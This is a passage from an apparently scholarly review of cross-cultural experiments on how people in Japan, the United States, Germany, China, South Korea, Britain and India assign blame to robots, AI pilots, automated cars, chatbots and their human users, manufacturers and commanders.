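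| Japan, switch story | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Japan and United States, chute story | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In 2015, Americans also blamed the human 20 points more than the robot for intervening. That gap did not appear in either later experiment. The remaining gap, when the agent holds back, is 8 to 9 points. In the chute experiment, its size did not differ reliably between the countries.

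If anything, the gap was larger in Japan (d = 0.42) than in the United States (d = 0.24), where it was not statistically significant on its own. This is odd, since psychologists first found the effect in Americans. The most likely explanation is chance, because the American sample was smaller and earlier American studies of the chute story found gaps of d = 0.43 and d = 0.42. Either way, the results give no reason to think that Japanese people lack the tendency.

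Komatsu and colleagues also looked only at people who had said that intervening was permissible and then learned that the agent had held back. Among them, the gap was just under 17 points in both countries. They consider these the most meaningful judgements, because for these people holding back violates a norm. But someone who thinks it permissible to open the chute may also think it permissible not to. In addition, the Japanese participants were more likely to say that intervening was permissible for the robot than for the human, so the people selected for the robot case may differ from those selected for the human case. The result for the full sample is therefore safer evidence, although the effect is smaller.

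### People who refuse to judge a robot

These averages leave out everyone who rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment. Komatsu and colleagues identified these people by searching their written explanations for keywords with a program, then checking the results by hand. Some wrote that it was just a robot, or that it had no mind or no moral capacities. Others said its designers were to blame.

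In the switch experiment, 39 of the 240 Japanese participants who read about a robot disqualified it (16.3 percent), compared with 32.0 percent in three older American studies, an apparent gap of about 16 points. When Komatsu and colleagues tested both countries together with the chute story, the rates were 18.7 percent in Japan and 25.1 percent in the United States, a gap of only about 6 points. Most of the narrowing came from the lower American rate, since the Japanese rate had hardly changed.

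The 6-point gap is the better estimate, because in that experiment both groups read the same story at the same time. It is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it depends on how the researchers sorted people's comments. The program's labels matched the human coders' for 97 percent of the American explanations but only 92 percent of the Japanese ones, and the coders settled the rest by discussion. Refusal may also have become more or less common since Komatsu and colleagues published their results in March 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

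Only 4.6 percent of participants in each country disqualified the robot from moral judgement when explaining what it was permitted to do, compared with 16.7 percent of Japanese and 23.8 percent of Americans when explaining how much blame it deserved. This difference makes sense because a machine can follow a rule without being able to weigh reasons or choose freely, which many people think blame requires.

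The experiment tested whether religious or cultural beliefs about robots explain why fewer Japanese participants refused to judge the robot. Japanese participants were more willing than Americans to say that robots can feel fear, pain and joy (an average of 3.45 out of 10, against 2.17). They also trusted the robot more, but more often pictured it as machine-like. None of these beliefs predicted the differences between the countries in disqualification or norm judgements. The results therefore support the animist theory's claim that Japanese people see more of a mind in robots, but not its further claim that this is why they are readier to judge them.

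Leaving out the people who refused also affects the blame ratings. In the chute experiment, they made up about 21 percent of those who read about a robot. If the researchers had kept them in and they had all given the robot zero blame, its average for holding back would have fallen from 23.7 to about 19, only 4 or 5 points above the human's. Its average for intervening would have fallen from 42.4 to about 33, well below the human's 41.2. We don't know what their ratings actually were. But the finding that people blame robots more applies to people who are willing to blame robots, and a court or a company facing public anger also has to deal with those who aren't.

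### A war crime by a human or an AI pilot

Kneer and Christen asked about an act that almost nobody would defend. In their story, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

They recruited participants through online work platforms and kept 307: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. The average age was between 36 and 40 in each country, so these groups were more alike than Komatsu and colleagues' Japanese students and American online workers. Each person read about one pilot and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

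Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. But they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table shows the size of these differences as Cohen's d. The combined figures in the last column come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft of the paper.

| Effect of replacing the human pilot with an AI | United States | Japan | Germany | All three |
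|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's moral responsibility falls | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| General's moral responsibility rises | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Change in the average for the two (not significant) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The results for the general look similar in the three countries, and the interaction between country and type of pilot was not significant (p = 0.62). The interactions for wrongness and for the average of the two men's ratings were not significant either.

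The results for the pilot are less clear. The gap between human and AI was nearly twice as large in Germany as in the United States. If the countries did not differ, variation this large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time (p = 0.088), above the usual cutoff of 5 percent. Kneer and Christen report considerable convergence between cultures, which is fair for the direction of the effects, since it was the same in every country. But with about 100 people per country, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in the size of the effects, so I would not conclude that Germans and Americans judge an AI pilot alike.

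Ratings also differed slightly between the countries. In Japan, the general's average rating was reliably above the midpoint of the scale whichever pilot he sent. In the United States and Germany, it was reliably above the midpoint only when he sent the AI. This fits Zemba and colleagues' finding that Japanese students hold leaders responsible for what others in the organisation do. A tendency among the Japanese participants to rate everyone highly is unlikely to explain the difference, because their average rating for the AI pilot was not reliably above the midpoint, while the American and German averages were. Still, an average can be reliably above the midpoint in one country and not in another even when the two averages are close.

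### Whether the general gets off more lightly

Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse humans "higher up in the chain of command" who work with an autonomous system. Their results for the general seem to show the opposite, since participants in all three countries held him more responsible when he sent EMEX2 than when he sent Woods.

The claim makes more sense if we compare the general who sends an AI pilot with a human pilot who drops the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen point out that the general is still held less responsible. Replacing the human pilot, Woods, with the AI pilot, EMEX2, removes the person readers would have held most responsible, and only some of that responsibility shifts to the general. The humans involved are therefore held less responsible as a group, even though the general is held more responsible than when he gives the same order to Woods.

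Contrary to Sparrow's reasoning about commanding officers in the argument about responsibility gaps, participants held the general more responsible for the aircraft he controlled less. Perhaps they thought that sending such a machine into battle was reckless in itself. They may also have thought, as Nyholm does, that someone who supervises a machine has to answer for it. Or they may have wanted a human to hold responsible, and the general was the only one left. Only then would he be the kind of scapegoat Danaher worries about. Kneer and Christen did not ask people for their reasons, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

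Kneer and Christen also averaged the ratings for the pilot and the general, and found no significant difference between the two versions. They take this as support for Danaher's claim that people want to hold somebody responsible even when a machine caused the harm. They argue that if people saw a responsibility gap, the ratings for the general and his AI pilot should be near the bottom of the scale, but they were well above the midpoint.

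I think this shows that people blame someone or something for the bombing. It doesn't show that they have the same amount of blame to assign in each version, because participants rated each party separately instead of dividing a fixed total. Half of the average in the AI version also comes from blame assigned to a machine, which no court can imprison. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted to punish anyone. Kneer and Christen concede in a footnote to their draft that the evidence for people being natural retributivists is mixed, and that retributivism is mainly a theory of punishment and may not apply to blame.

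### Why the mine and the war give different results

People blamed the robot at least as much as the human in the mine dilemma, but held the AI less responsible than the human in the war scenario. Culture does not explain this difference, since both studies included Americans and Japanese.

One possible reason is how much sympathy the human deserves. People may go easy on a repairman who shrinks from killing someone, but a pilot who bombs soldiers who have surrendered has no comparable excuse. If machines usually get more blame because people make allowances only for humans, they should not get more blame when the human has no excuse.

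A military experiment in which the human does have an excuse gives some support to this idea. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) described a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that must either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for both. In the mine, however, people had blamed the human less for holding back. Their judgements of the human therefore seem to change more with the situation than their judgements of the machine.

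Part of the difference could also come from how the studies handled people who refuse to judge machines. Komatsu and colleagues removed them before comparing blame, but Kneer and Christen did not, so anyone who thought a machine can't be morally responsible could give EMEX2 a 1 and lower its average. The questions also differed: one team asked how much blame the agent deserved, and the other asked how morally responsible it was. To find out how much each of these matters, someone would have to run both stories with the same questions and exclusions.

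### Whether people balk at blaming machines

Most people in these three countries seem willing to regard a machine as morally responsible, contrary to Sparrow's remark that we typically baulk at the idea. Between 75 and 84 percent of Komatsu and colleagues' participants were willing to judge the robot. Kneer and Christen's participants rated the AI pilot above the midpoint on average in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan, even though they had just answered a separate question about causal responsibility.

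People also blame machines they have met. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an American experiment in which a robot called Robovie gave students the wrong count of the items they had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of the students argued with it, and about 65 percent of the 40 held it at least somewhat morally accountable. They considered it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

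But about a fifth of the participants in the chute experiment did balk, as did about a third in older American studies. An average near the middle of the scale, like the AI pilot's in Japan, could even hide a split between people who think the question is absurd and people who blame the machine heavily.

People who say they blame a machine may also be using the word in a different sense from Sparrow's. *Crossed Wires* reports six studies in which people assigned responsibility and blame to an artefact that violated a norm, apparently in a sense that is broadly normative but not distinctively moral. In this sense, someone can blame a faulty machine for doing what it was not supposed to do without thinking that it deserves criticism. If so, the ratings would be weaker evidence about the responsibility gap than they seem.

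*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) gives a reason to take the ratings more literally. In the study's story, a human employee, a company or a robot called Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The 513 participants, all in the United States according to an early draft, blamed the three to a fairly similar degree. Participants could then choose weaker descriptions of Jarvis's state of mind, such as that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks or merely had information. They did not switch to these descriptions for the robot. They may therefore really think that the robot knows what it is doing, which would make it a more natural target of moral blame.

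Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it harmed nobody, a result that is harder to interpret. They suggest that when there are victims, people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. If they are right, experiments about harmless wrongdoing may overstate how much people would blame a machine after a real disaster. But the finding surprised them, and it comes from one story in one country.

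These results don't show that people are right to blame machines. Someone who agrees with Sparrow that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer can accept all of them and conclude that most people are mistaken, but can't rely on public intuition to prevent the mistake.

### The missing developer

Neither Komatsu and colleagues nor Kneer and Christen asked how much the developer was to blame. The mine story doesn't mention who built the robot or which company put it to work. The general in the war story is a deployer, or perhaps a user, but the story doesn't include anyone who programmed EMEX2, although Sparrow discusses the programmer at length in the original argument.

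So these experiments can't test the prediction that Japanese people blame organisations more than Americans do, at least where the organisation is the company that built the AI. They also can't show whether the general's extra responsibility would remain if participants could blame a manufacturer as well. The ratings of the machine itself may also be too high, because a participant who thinks that bad software caused the bombing can only express this by giving EMEX2 or the general a higher number.

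Developers appear only in the disqualification data, where Komatsu and colleagues put people who blamed the robot's designers in the same category as people who wrote that it was just a robot. The 6-point gap between the countries could mean that more Americans think robots are incapable of moral choice, or that more Americans thought of the designers. The second possibility would be hard to reconcile with the theory that Japanese people, more than Americans, look past the individual agent to the organisation behind it. Komatsu and colleagues could find out by counting the two groups separately in the written explanations they already have.

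## Automated car crashes, judged in China, South Korea and elsewhere

Most experiments about automated cars include the developer, who is missing from the mine and war stories. Participants read that a car hit a pedestrian, and they judge the person inside, the manufacturer and sometimes the car itself. Usually the car's system has simply failed, as in Tempe, so these stories resemble the accidents that courts and companies deal with more than runaway-train stories do.

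The stories differ mainly in how much the person in the car has to do. Engineers divide cars into six levels of automation, from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the human is only a passenger. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but a human has to supervise it, and at Level 3 the human is a backup who steps in when necessary.

### Responsibility as automation rises

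The main comparisons between countries come from Peng Liu's group at Zhejiang University in China. In *Human and machine drivers*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) asked 1,657 people in China and South Korea about hypothetical crashes similar to the one in Tempe. The person in the car was either a supervisor, a backup driver or a passenger. The more automated the car, the less responsible participants held that person, partly because they thought the person had less control. When a backup driver and the system caused the crash together, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

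The effect of automation went in the same direction in both countries, whether the pedestrian died or was only injured, and whether participants rated the person's responsibility or divided a fixed total of responsibility. This shows that Chinese and Korean participants reason similarly about automation, but not that they hold the person equally responsible.

So far, this matches Matthias's traditional rule that responsibility follows control. If people followed the rule strictly, they would hold a passenger in a Level 5 car no more responsible than a passenger in a taxi.

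### Passengers in driverless cars

In an experiment by Bennett and colleagues, about a third of participants still blamed the person in a fully automated car. But the scenario called that person a "driver", and some participants may have answered carelessly. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) therefore used an ordinary taxi passenger for comparison. They ran six experiments in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 people in total.

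In the basic story, a car with no steering wheel or pedals carries its owner, who is looking at a phone. The driving system fails, and the car injures a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road. In other versions, the person inside is a passenger in a driverless robotaxi or an ordinary taxi. Participants divided 10 points of responsibility between this person and another party, which was the manufacturer for the private car, the manufacturer and operator for the robotaxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. The researchers did not offer the car itself as an option, because they don't consider machines moral agents.

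Participants gave the owner the most responsibility, the robotaxi passenger less and the taxi passenger the least. Across the five most similar experiments, responsibility ratings were 1.07 standard deviations higher for the owner than for the taxi passenger, and 0.67 higher for the robotaxi passenger. These differences are much larger than the gap between robots and humans in the American mine experiments, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Still, participants did not see the owner or the robotaxi passenger as the main party at fault.

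The result held when participants rated the person inside without dividing points. It also held when they imagined being that person, which is surprising because people usually make excuses for themselves. In another version, the person was still waiting for the car when it crashed. Participants then treated the two taxi passengers alike, but still gave the owner of the private car 0.70 points more than the person waiting for an ordinary taxi. Ownership itself therefore seems to matter, although it can't explain why people hold a robotaxi passenger responsible.

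Zhai, Wang and Liu asked separately about causal responsibility, blame and legal liability, but averaged the answers because they were so similar. We therefore can't tell from the average whether people think a robotaxi passenger deserves criticism, or only that the passenger helped cause the crash by ordering the car.

Another weakness of the comparison is that an ordinary taxi has a driver, an obvious person to blame, whereas a robotaxi has only companies. Some of the passenger's extra responsibility may arise because no one else is in the car. Separate ratings reduce this problem, but readers of the taxi story still know there was a driver.

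### The difference between China and South Korea

One pair of these experiments compared 395 people in China with 360 in South Korea. On average, the Korean participants gave the person inside 0.79 more of the 10 points than the Chinese participants did, and so gave the manufacturers and taxi drivers 0.79 fewer (p < 0.001).

Chinese and South Korean participants differed in how much responsibility they assigned overall, but not significantly in how responsibility varied with the type of car (p = 0.099). Still, the type of car seemed to matter less in South Korea, where it explained about 8 percent of the variation in responsibility, compared with 17 percent in China. Korean participants also didn't reliably distinguish the owner of a driverless car from a robotaxi passenger. A larger experiment might therefore find that the effect of car type differs between the two countries.

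The Korean results could reflect a habit of dividing points more evenly rather than a different view of passengers. Participants in both countries thought the person inside the car was less responsible than the other party, so a more even split would raise that person's share in every version, including the one about an ordinary taxi. It would raise the lowest shares most, which would also make the type of car seem to matter less. A general preference for high numbers can't explain the difference between the countries, because participants were dividing a fixed total.

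The Korean participants were also older, with an average age of 41 compared with 30 in China. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether people had a driving licence, but not for other differences, such as how familiar people were with automated cars.

Even if the difference is real, most of the theories about culture don't predict it, because they contrast East Asians with Westerners, or Japan with the United States. These experiments had no Western participants, so they can't show, for instance, whether people in China or South Korea blame manufacturers more than Americans do.

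### Control and foresight

The researchers first suspected that people overestimate how much control a passenger has in a driverless car. Before describing the crash, they asked the Chinese and Korean participants how much the person inside controlled the driving. In each country, participants thought the owner, the robotaxi passenger and the taxi passenger had about equal control. Participants who thought the person had more control assigned more responsibility, but perceived control can't explain why they judged the three people differently.

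Another experiment, with 369 people in China, tested whether foresight was the explanation. Participants said how far the owner or passenger should have expected such an accident and its consequences. They expected the most foresight from the driverless car's owner and the least from the taxi passenger. These expectations statistically accounted for 0.81 of the roughly 2-point gap between the owner and the taxi passenger, and 0.48 of the roughly 1-point gap between the robotaxi passenger and the taxi passenger.

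Foresight therefore explains less than half of each gap, and even that may be an overestimate. Participants answered the foresight questions after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made. Saying that someone "should have expected" an accident is also close to blaming them for it. A better test would vary what the passenger knew, for example by having the robotaxi company publish its accident record. The researchers did not ask their Korean participants about foresight, so the study can't show whether it explains the difference between the countries.

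Control also matters less than one might expect when the person does have a steering wheel. In 2022, a team in the Netherlands published an experiment in which 250 licensed drivers, recruited online, read about a partially automated car. After driving itself for a long time, the car suddenly asks the driver to take over, and the driver fails to do so in time. The driver was attentive in some versions and, in others, had been distracted for seconds or minutes by the entertainment system or by mind-wandering.

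Participants blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, even though they understood that distraction made the driver less able to prevent the crash. It made no difference whether the distraction was deliberate. They blamed the driver far more than the car or the manufacturer, and did not shift any blame to either when the driver was less able to act. The researchers consider this unreasonable, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them.

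This seems to contradict the survey of Chinese and Korean participants, who held people less responsible when they had less control, but the two studies varied different things. The survey changed the person's job from supervisor to passenger, while the Dutch experiment kept the job the same and changed how well the driver could do it. People seem to excuse someone who has no duty to intervene, but not someone who has the duty and can't carry it out. We would expect this from Hamilton and Sanders's work on roles, although they didn't study cars or these countries.

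Many of the Dutch team's participants explained their answers by saying that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have supervised it. Some mentioned the manual, which Matthias also treated as the point where responsibility passes from maker to user. A manufacturer can therefore influence how people assign blame by writing down duties that drivers probably can't fulfil.

### An apparent conflict between American and Chinese results

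Two well-known sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether people blame the human or the machine more. One set is American and the other is probably Chinese, so culture may seem to explain the conflict.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports the American experiments. The stories describe a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can intervene. Each driver may be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver makes a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would have missed. In others, both make mistakes, as the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve. Participants gave separate ratings, from 0 to 100, to the human and to either the car or the company that designed it.

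When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about 60 points more than the other, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, and the table shows by how much in each of the five experiments. The figures for the first three experiments combine ratings of blame and causal responsibility.

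| Date | American participants | Type of story | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 389 online workers | Dilemma with one or five victims | 3.6 |
| May 2017 | 382 online workers | Short story | 17.5 |
| September 2017 | 786 online workers | Short story | 16.9 |
| January 2019 | 375 online workers | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| March 2019 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

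The human received more blame every time, but the size of the gap varied greatly. The last two experiments used the same design two months apart and differed mainly in their samples. The gap was 10.7 points among online workers and 2.6 points in a representative sample, which gives the best estimate for Americans in general. A change of sample within one country can therefore shift the gap by about 8 points, which researchers could easily mistake for a cultural difference if the samples came from two countries.

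Awad and colleagues also found that people blame a machine less when it has a human partner. In the September 2017 experiment, the machine as main driver scored 57.2 when a human monitored it and 68.0 when another machine did, although it behaved identically. A machine driving alone scored 75.6 in the May experiment. The researchers suggest that people may prefer to attribute an accident to a voluntary human act, but they consider the question open.

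Liu and Du reported the opposite bias. According to the Society for Risk Analysis in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, they described crashes of a self-driving car under human supervision, caused by either the automated system or the human driver. Participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer than to a human driver who caused the same harm. They also thought the automation's crash was more severe and that its victim should receive more compensation. Liu and Du call this "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggest that crashes caused by machines provoke stronger negative feelings. Their participants were probably Chinese, since Liu was then at Tianjin University and his group has mostly recruited in China.

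### Culture or the design of the story

The answer format is unlikely to explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues used separate ratings, and Liu and Du, whose rating questions Zhai, Wang and Liu later adapted, seem to have done the same. The group's later experiments also gave similar results whether participants rated people or divided points.

The more important difference between the studies is who made the mistake. Americans blamed the human more when both drivers had failed, whereas Liu and Du's participants compared a crash caused only by the machine with one caused only by the human. Culture doesn't seem to explain the different results, because Westerners also seem to blame the machine more when it drives alone, and Chinese participants don't seem to blame it more when both drivers fail.

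The first prediction fails in an experiment by Liu's own group. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) described a crash caused by both a distracted driver and a faulty driving system. Participants held a test driver, whose job was to watch the system, more responsible than the manufacturer. They held an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equally responsible. Neither comparison showed a bias against the machine's side, and the result for the ordinary driver is close to the 2.6-point gap in the representative American sample.

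This experiment also supports the Dutch finding about distraction. Some versions implied that anyone supervising such a car would become bored and inattentive, while others implied that the driver could have stayed alert. Participants' judgments of the driver did not differ significantly between the two.

Several experiments count against the second prediction. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), working in Britain, found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver, even in situations that are harder for a machine than for a human. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University report that people blamed the automated car more than the human-driven one in five of six matched accident scenarios.

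*Road rage against the machine* (2025) adds evidence from the United States. It tested OpenAI's language models on experiments from one American and one Chinese study. In both studies, people had judged machine drivers more harshly than human drivers for identical harm. GPT-4 showed the same bias, but the older GPT-3.5 did not. A new group of human participants, who read a different crash story, also showed the bias. The models' responses are weak evidence about culture, but the human results suggest that blaming machine drivers more is not unique to China.

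The best evidence comes from one country, the United Kingdom. Awad and Liu, whose earlier results seem to conflict, worked together on *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025). They asked 321 people, and then a representative sample of 1,042 more, about driving and air traffic control. People blamed the AI more than the human when it was a "manager" at Level 5, but blamed the human more when the AI was a "trainee" at Level 3. The same reversal occurred in air traffic control, so it isn't limited to driving.

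| Country | Situation | Who receives more blame |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human and machine share control and both fail | The human, slightly in the representative sample |
| Probably China | Either the human or the automation causes the crash | The automation and its manufacturer |
| Probably China | Human and machine both fail | A test driver more than the manufacturer, but an ordinary driver equally |
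| United Kingdom | The AI is in charge (Level 5) | The AI |
| United Kingdom | The AI is a trainee (Level 3) | The human |

Both results occur in Britain, so culture isn't needed to explain them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) similarly concludes, from some of the same experiments, that whether people put more blame on the human or the machine depends on what researchers compare.

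Mei and colleagues found that British people also blamed the AI more at Level 0, where it is only a tool. One would expect them to blame the human who uses it, as people did in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, an experiment about a driver with an AI assistant. Participants in that experiment held an active assistant much less responsible for a crash than the driver (d = 1.19).

The other concerns crashes in which the human and the machine share control but only one makes a mistake. Liu and Du found a bias against the machine, whereas Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference. The design of the studies explains less of this disagreement, and a difference between Chinese and American participants remains possible. But the mistake in the American stories was unusually blatant, since the second driver steered into a pedestrian for no reason. People may find that equally inexcusable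 in a human and a machine.

Most of these participants judged cars they had to imagine. The Americans answered between 2016 and 2019, and half of the key comparisons in their experiments involved cars that few of them could have driven. The British results suggest that the broad pattern still held in 2025, but the gaps may well have changed in size as people got used to robotaxis.

### Recent evidence from Japan

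Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. The crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on an ordinary trip, 21 still chose the crew, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers for emergency trips were similar. Those who chose the crew for both kinds of trip gave the crew about 8.5 points out of 10 for responsibility.

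So most of these respondents would hold their own colleagues responsible for a car that drives itself, whereas the Chinese and Korean participants saw the person in a driverless car as the less responsible party. An ambulance crew has professional duties that a private passenger doesn't have, so it would be a mistake to attribute this difference to nationality. Some respondents may also have assumed that the crew would still have to supervise the driving. Only one of them had ridden in a highly automated vehicle, and one wrote that they would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible.

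The survey is at most weak evidence against the theory that Japanese people look past the individual to the organisation. Only five of the 34 respondents chose the fire department, but without a matching survey elsewhere, we don't know whether that is a low number. Respondents also had to pick one main party, so they could have thought the department nearly as responsible as the crew.

For a master's thesis on tolerance of the risks of self-driving AI, Shiraishi (2026) asked Japanese and English speakers to choose who was most responsible for an accident. Roughly 100 speakers of each language imagined themselves as the user, and similar numbers judged the accident as outsiders. When they imagined being the user, Japanese speakers chose the user and the manufacturer about equally often, while more than half of the English speakers chose the manufacturer. As outsiders, both groups chose the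 manufacturer most often, but Japanese speakers were still more likely than English speakers to choose the user.

The theory of collective agency would suggest the opposite result if people treat the manufacturer as the relevant organisation. The result fits better with the idea that people in collectivist cultures see AI as an extension of the user. But the evidence is weak, because the samples were small and the English speakers may come from many countries. The results for the AI were also inconsistent, as English speakers chose it more often when they imagined being the user, while Japanese speakers chose it more often as outsiders. Each person could choose only one party, so Japanese speakers may blame manufacturers as much as English speakers do but blame users more.

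## AI-written content, AI advice and AI agents

The experiments so far involve machines that drive, fly or switch trains. Most people now encounter AI as a chatbot that writes text, a source of advice, or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Two studies compare how people in different places judge such systems. One, about a blogger, had participants in four countries. The other, about advice to drone operators, had participants in India and in a group of mostly Western countries. The experiments closest to today's AI agents don't compare people from different places.

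### A blogger who publishes disinformation

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a blogger called Robin. Depending on the version of the story, Robin writes a post without AI, using information from the internet, uses a standard chatbot such as ChatGPT, or uses a personalised model with extra training on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin skims the post and then publishes it. Some participants learned that the post was full of useful information and rated how much credit Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. Others learned that it was full of harmful disinformation and rated how much blame Robin deserved.

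The researchers expected the type of AI to affect credit but not blame. They reasoned that someone who has a chatbot do the work puts in less effort and so earns less credit, unless the chatbot draws on that person's own past work. But they considered it careless to publish text without checking it, however it was produced.

The credit ratings mostly fitted this. Participants gave Robin less credit for using the standard chatbot than for writing the post without AI, by 12 points in China, 19 in the UK and 25 in the United States. Using the personalised model did not significantly reduce credit in any of these countries. British, American and Singaporean participants gave 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. In China, the difference was only 5 points and could be due to chance.

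The countries differed more over blame. The table shows how many points of blame each kind of AI added or removed, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Change in Robin's blame, out of 100 | Standard chatbot instead of no AI | Personalised model instead of no AI | Personalised instead of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +11.4* | +13.2* | +1.8 |
| United States | +5.5 | +2.7 | −2.7 |
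| China | −3.1 | +2.2 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | No usable data | No usable data | +3.7 |

British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of AI (d = 0.67 for the standard chatbot and 0.78 for the personalised model). These differences remained when the researchers adjusted for people's experience with chatbots, their worry about AI replacing people and their general attitude to technology. In the United States and China, using AI made no reliable difference.

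So using AI did not significantly reduce the blame Robin received in any of these three countries. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." But Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, so participants may also have blamed the chatbot or the company behind it.

The researchers analysed each country separately, which doesn't show how much the British and Americans differ, but the published figures allow a rough check. For the standard chatbot, the British and American effects differ by 6 points, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.13). For the personalised model, they differ by about 10 points, which is harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.007). The British effects also differ clearly from the Chinese ones for both kinds of AI.

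These differences in pattern are exploratory. Earp and colleagues preregistered their two hypotheses but did not plan to compare countries, and several comparisons across several countries will probably show some differences by chance. They also had to exclude a much larger share of participants in the UK and the United States than in China. They have no explanation for the British result and say it first needs to be replicated.

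The Chinese result for the personalised model is even weaker. It was barely significant (d = 0.34, p = 0.045), and no longer significant after adjustment for experience and attitudes (p = 0.096). The British and Singaporean results were in the same direction, so the effect may not be specific to China. Earp and colleagues plausibly suggest that some people may trace a personalised model's errors to faults in the user's past writing, but this can't explain why British participants also blamed Robin more for using a standard chatbot.

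The Singapore data can't be used to answer the main question because of a programming error. Participants who were supposed to read about a blogger who didn't use AI saw information about language models before they gave their ratings. The researchers excluded these participants, which left no control group.

Chinese participants reacted less strongly than British ones to Robin's use of AI, and they did not give Robin clearly more credit for using the personalised model, which comes closest to being an extension of its user. If people in collectivist cultures see AI as an extension of the user, both results should have been the opposite.

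### Drone operators in India and in OECD countries

Robin is the only person in the story anyone could blame. In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) asked about more parties, including the AI's programmer and seller. The team included Kneer and Christen, who ran the experiment about the AI pilot.

Participants played a simulation in which they operated drones, either to rescue people or to defend against terrorists. They made several decisions, each time with 30 seconds to choose among three options that differed in how many people they might save or kill and how likely they were to do so. No option was clearly the best. An expert either recommended an option or made a choice that the participant could override. Everyone worked once with a human expert and once with an AI. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible each party was for the outcome.

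The study surveyed 302 people in India and 351 in countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Japan and South Korea also belong to the OECD, but 96 percent of this group's answers came from Europe and North America. The averages below come from the researchers' regression before they adjusted for differences between the samples.

| Average responsibility, from 1 to 7 | India | OECD countries |
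|---|---|---|
| The participant, when working with the AI | 5.85 | 5.95 |
| Human expert | 5.10 | 4.30 |
| AI expert | 4.49 | 2.60 |
| Programmer of the AI | 4.87 | 3.56 |
| Seller of the AI | 4.72 | 3.62 |

Indian and OECD participants rated their own responsibility about equally high, but the Indian participants assigned more responsibility to every other party, with the largest difference for the AI. The similar self-ratings make it unlikely that the Indian participants simply preferred high numbers.

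OECD participants rated the human expert 1.70 points more responsible than the AI, while Indian participants rated the human only 0.61 points more responsible. Agrawal and colleagues write in their abstract that Indians assigned the two experts equal responsibility, but the 0.61-point gap is statistically significant in their own regression. Indian participants therefore did distinguish between the human and the AI, but less than OECD participants did. A higher opinion of the AI doesn't explain the smaller gap, since Indian participants rated its abilities lower than OECD participants did.

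The researchers suggest that people in a collectivist culture spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to the outcome, perhaps including artificial agents. This fits the theory of collective agency better than most of the evidence about cars does. In particular, the Indian participants held the programmer and the seller more responsible but did not hold themselves less responsible, as one would expect if blaming the organisation doesn't reduce the user's share of the blame.

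But the samples differed in more than culture. The researchers recruited Indians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the others through Prolific, both online work platforms. The Indians were older (35 on average, compared with 25), fewer of them were women (24 percent, compared with 58), and more had studied mathematics (81 percent, compared with 36). After Agrawal and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the AI's rating was still 1.67 points higher in India. However, they adjusted only the general level of each person's ratings and did not test whether age or mathematical training affects the gap between human and AI, so the pattern difference could still come from the make-up of the samples.

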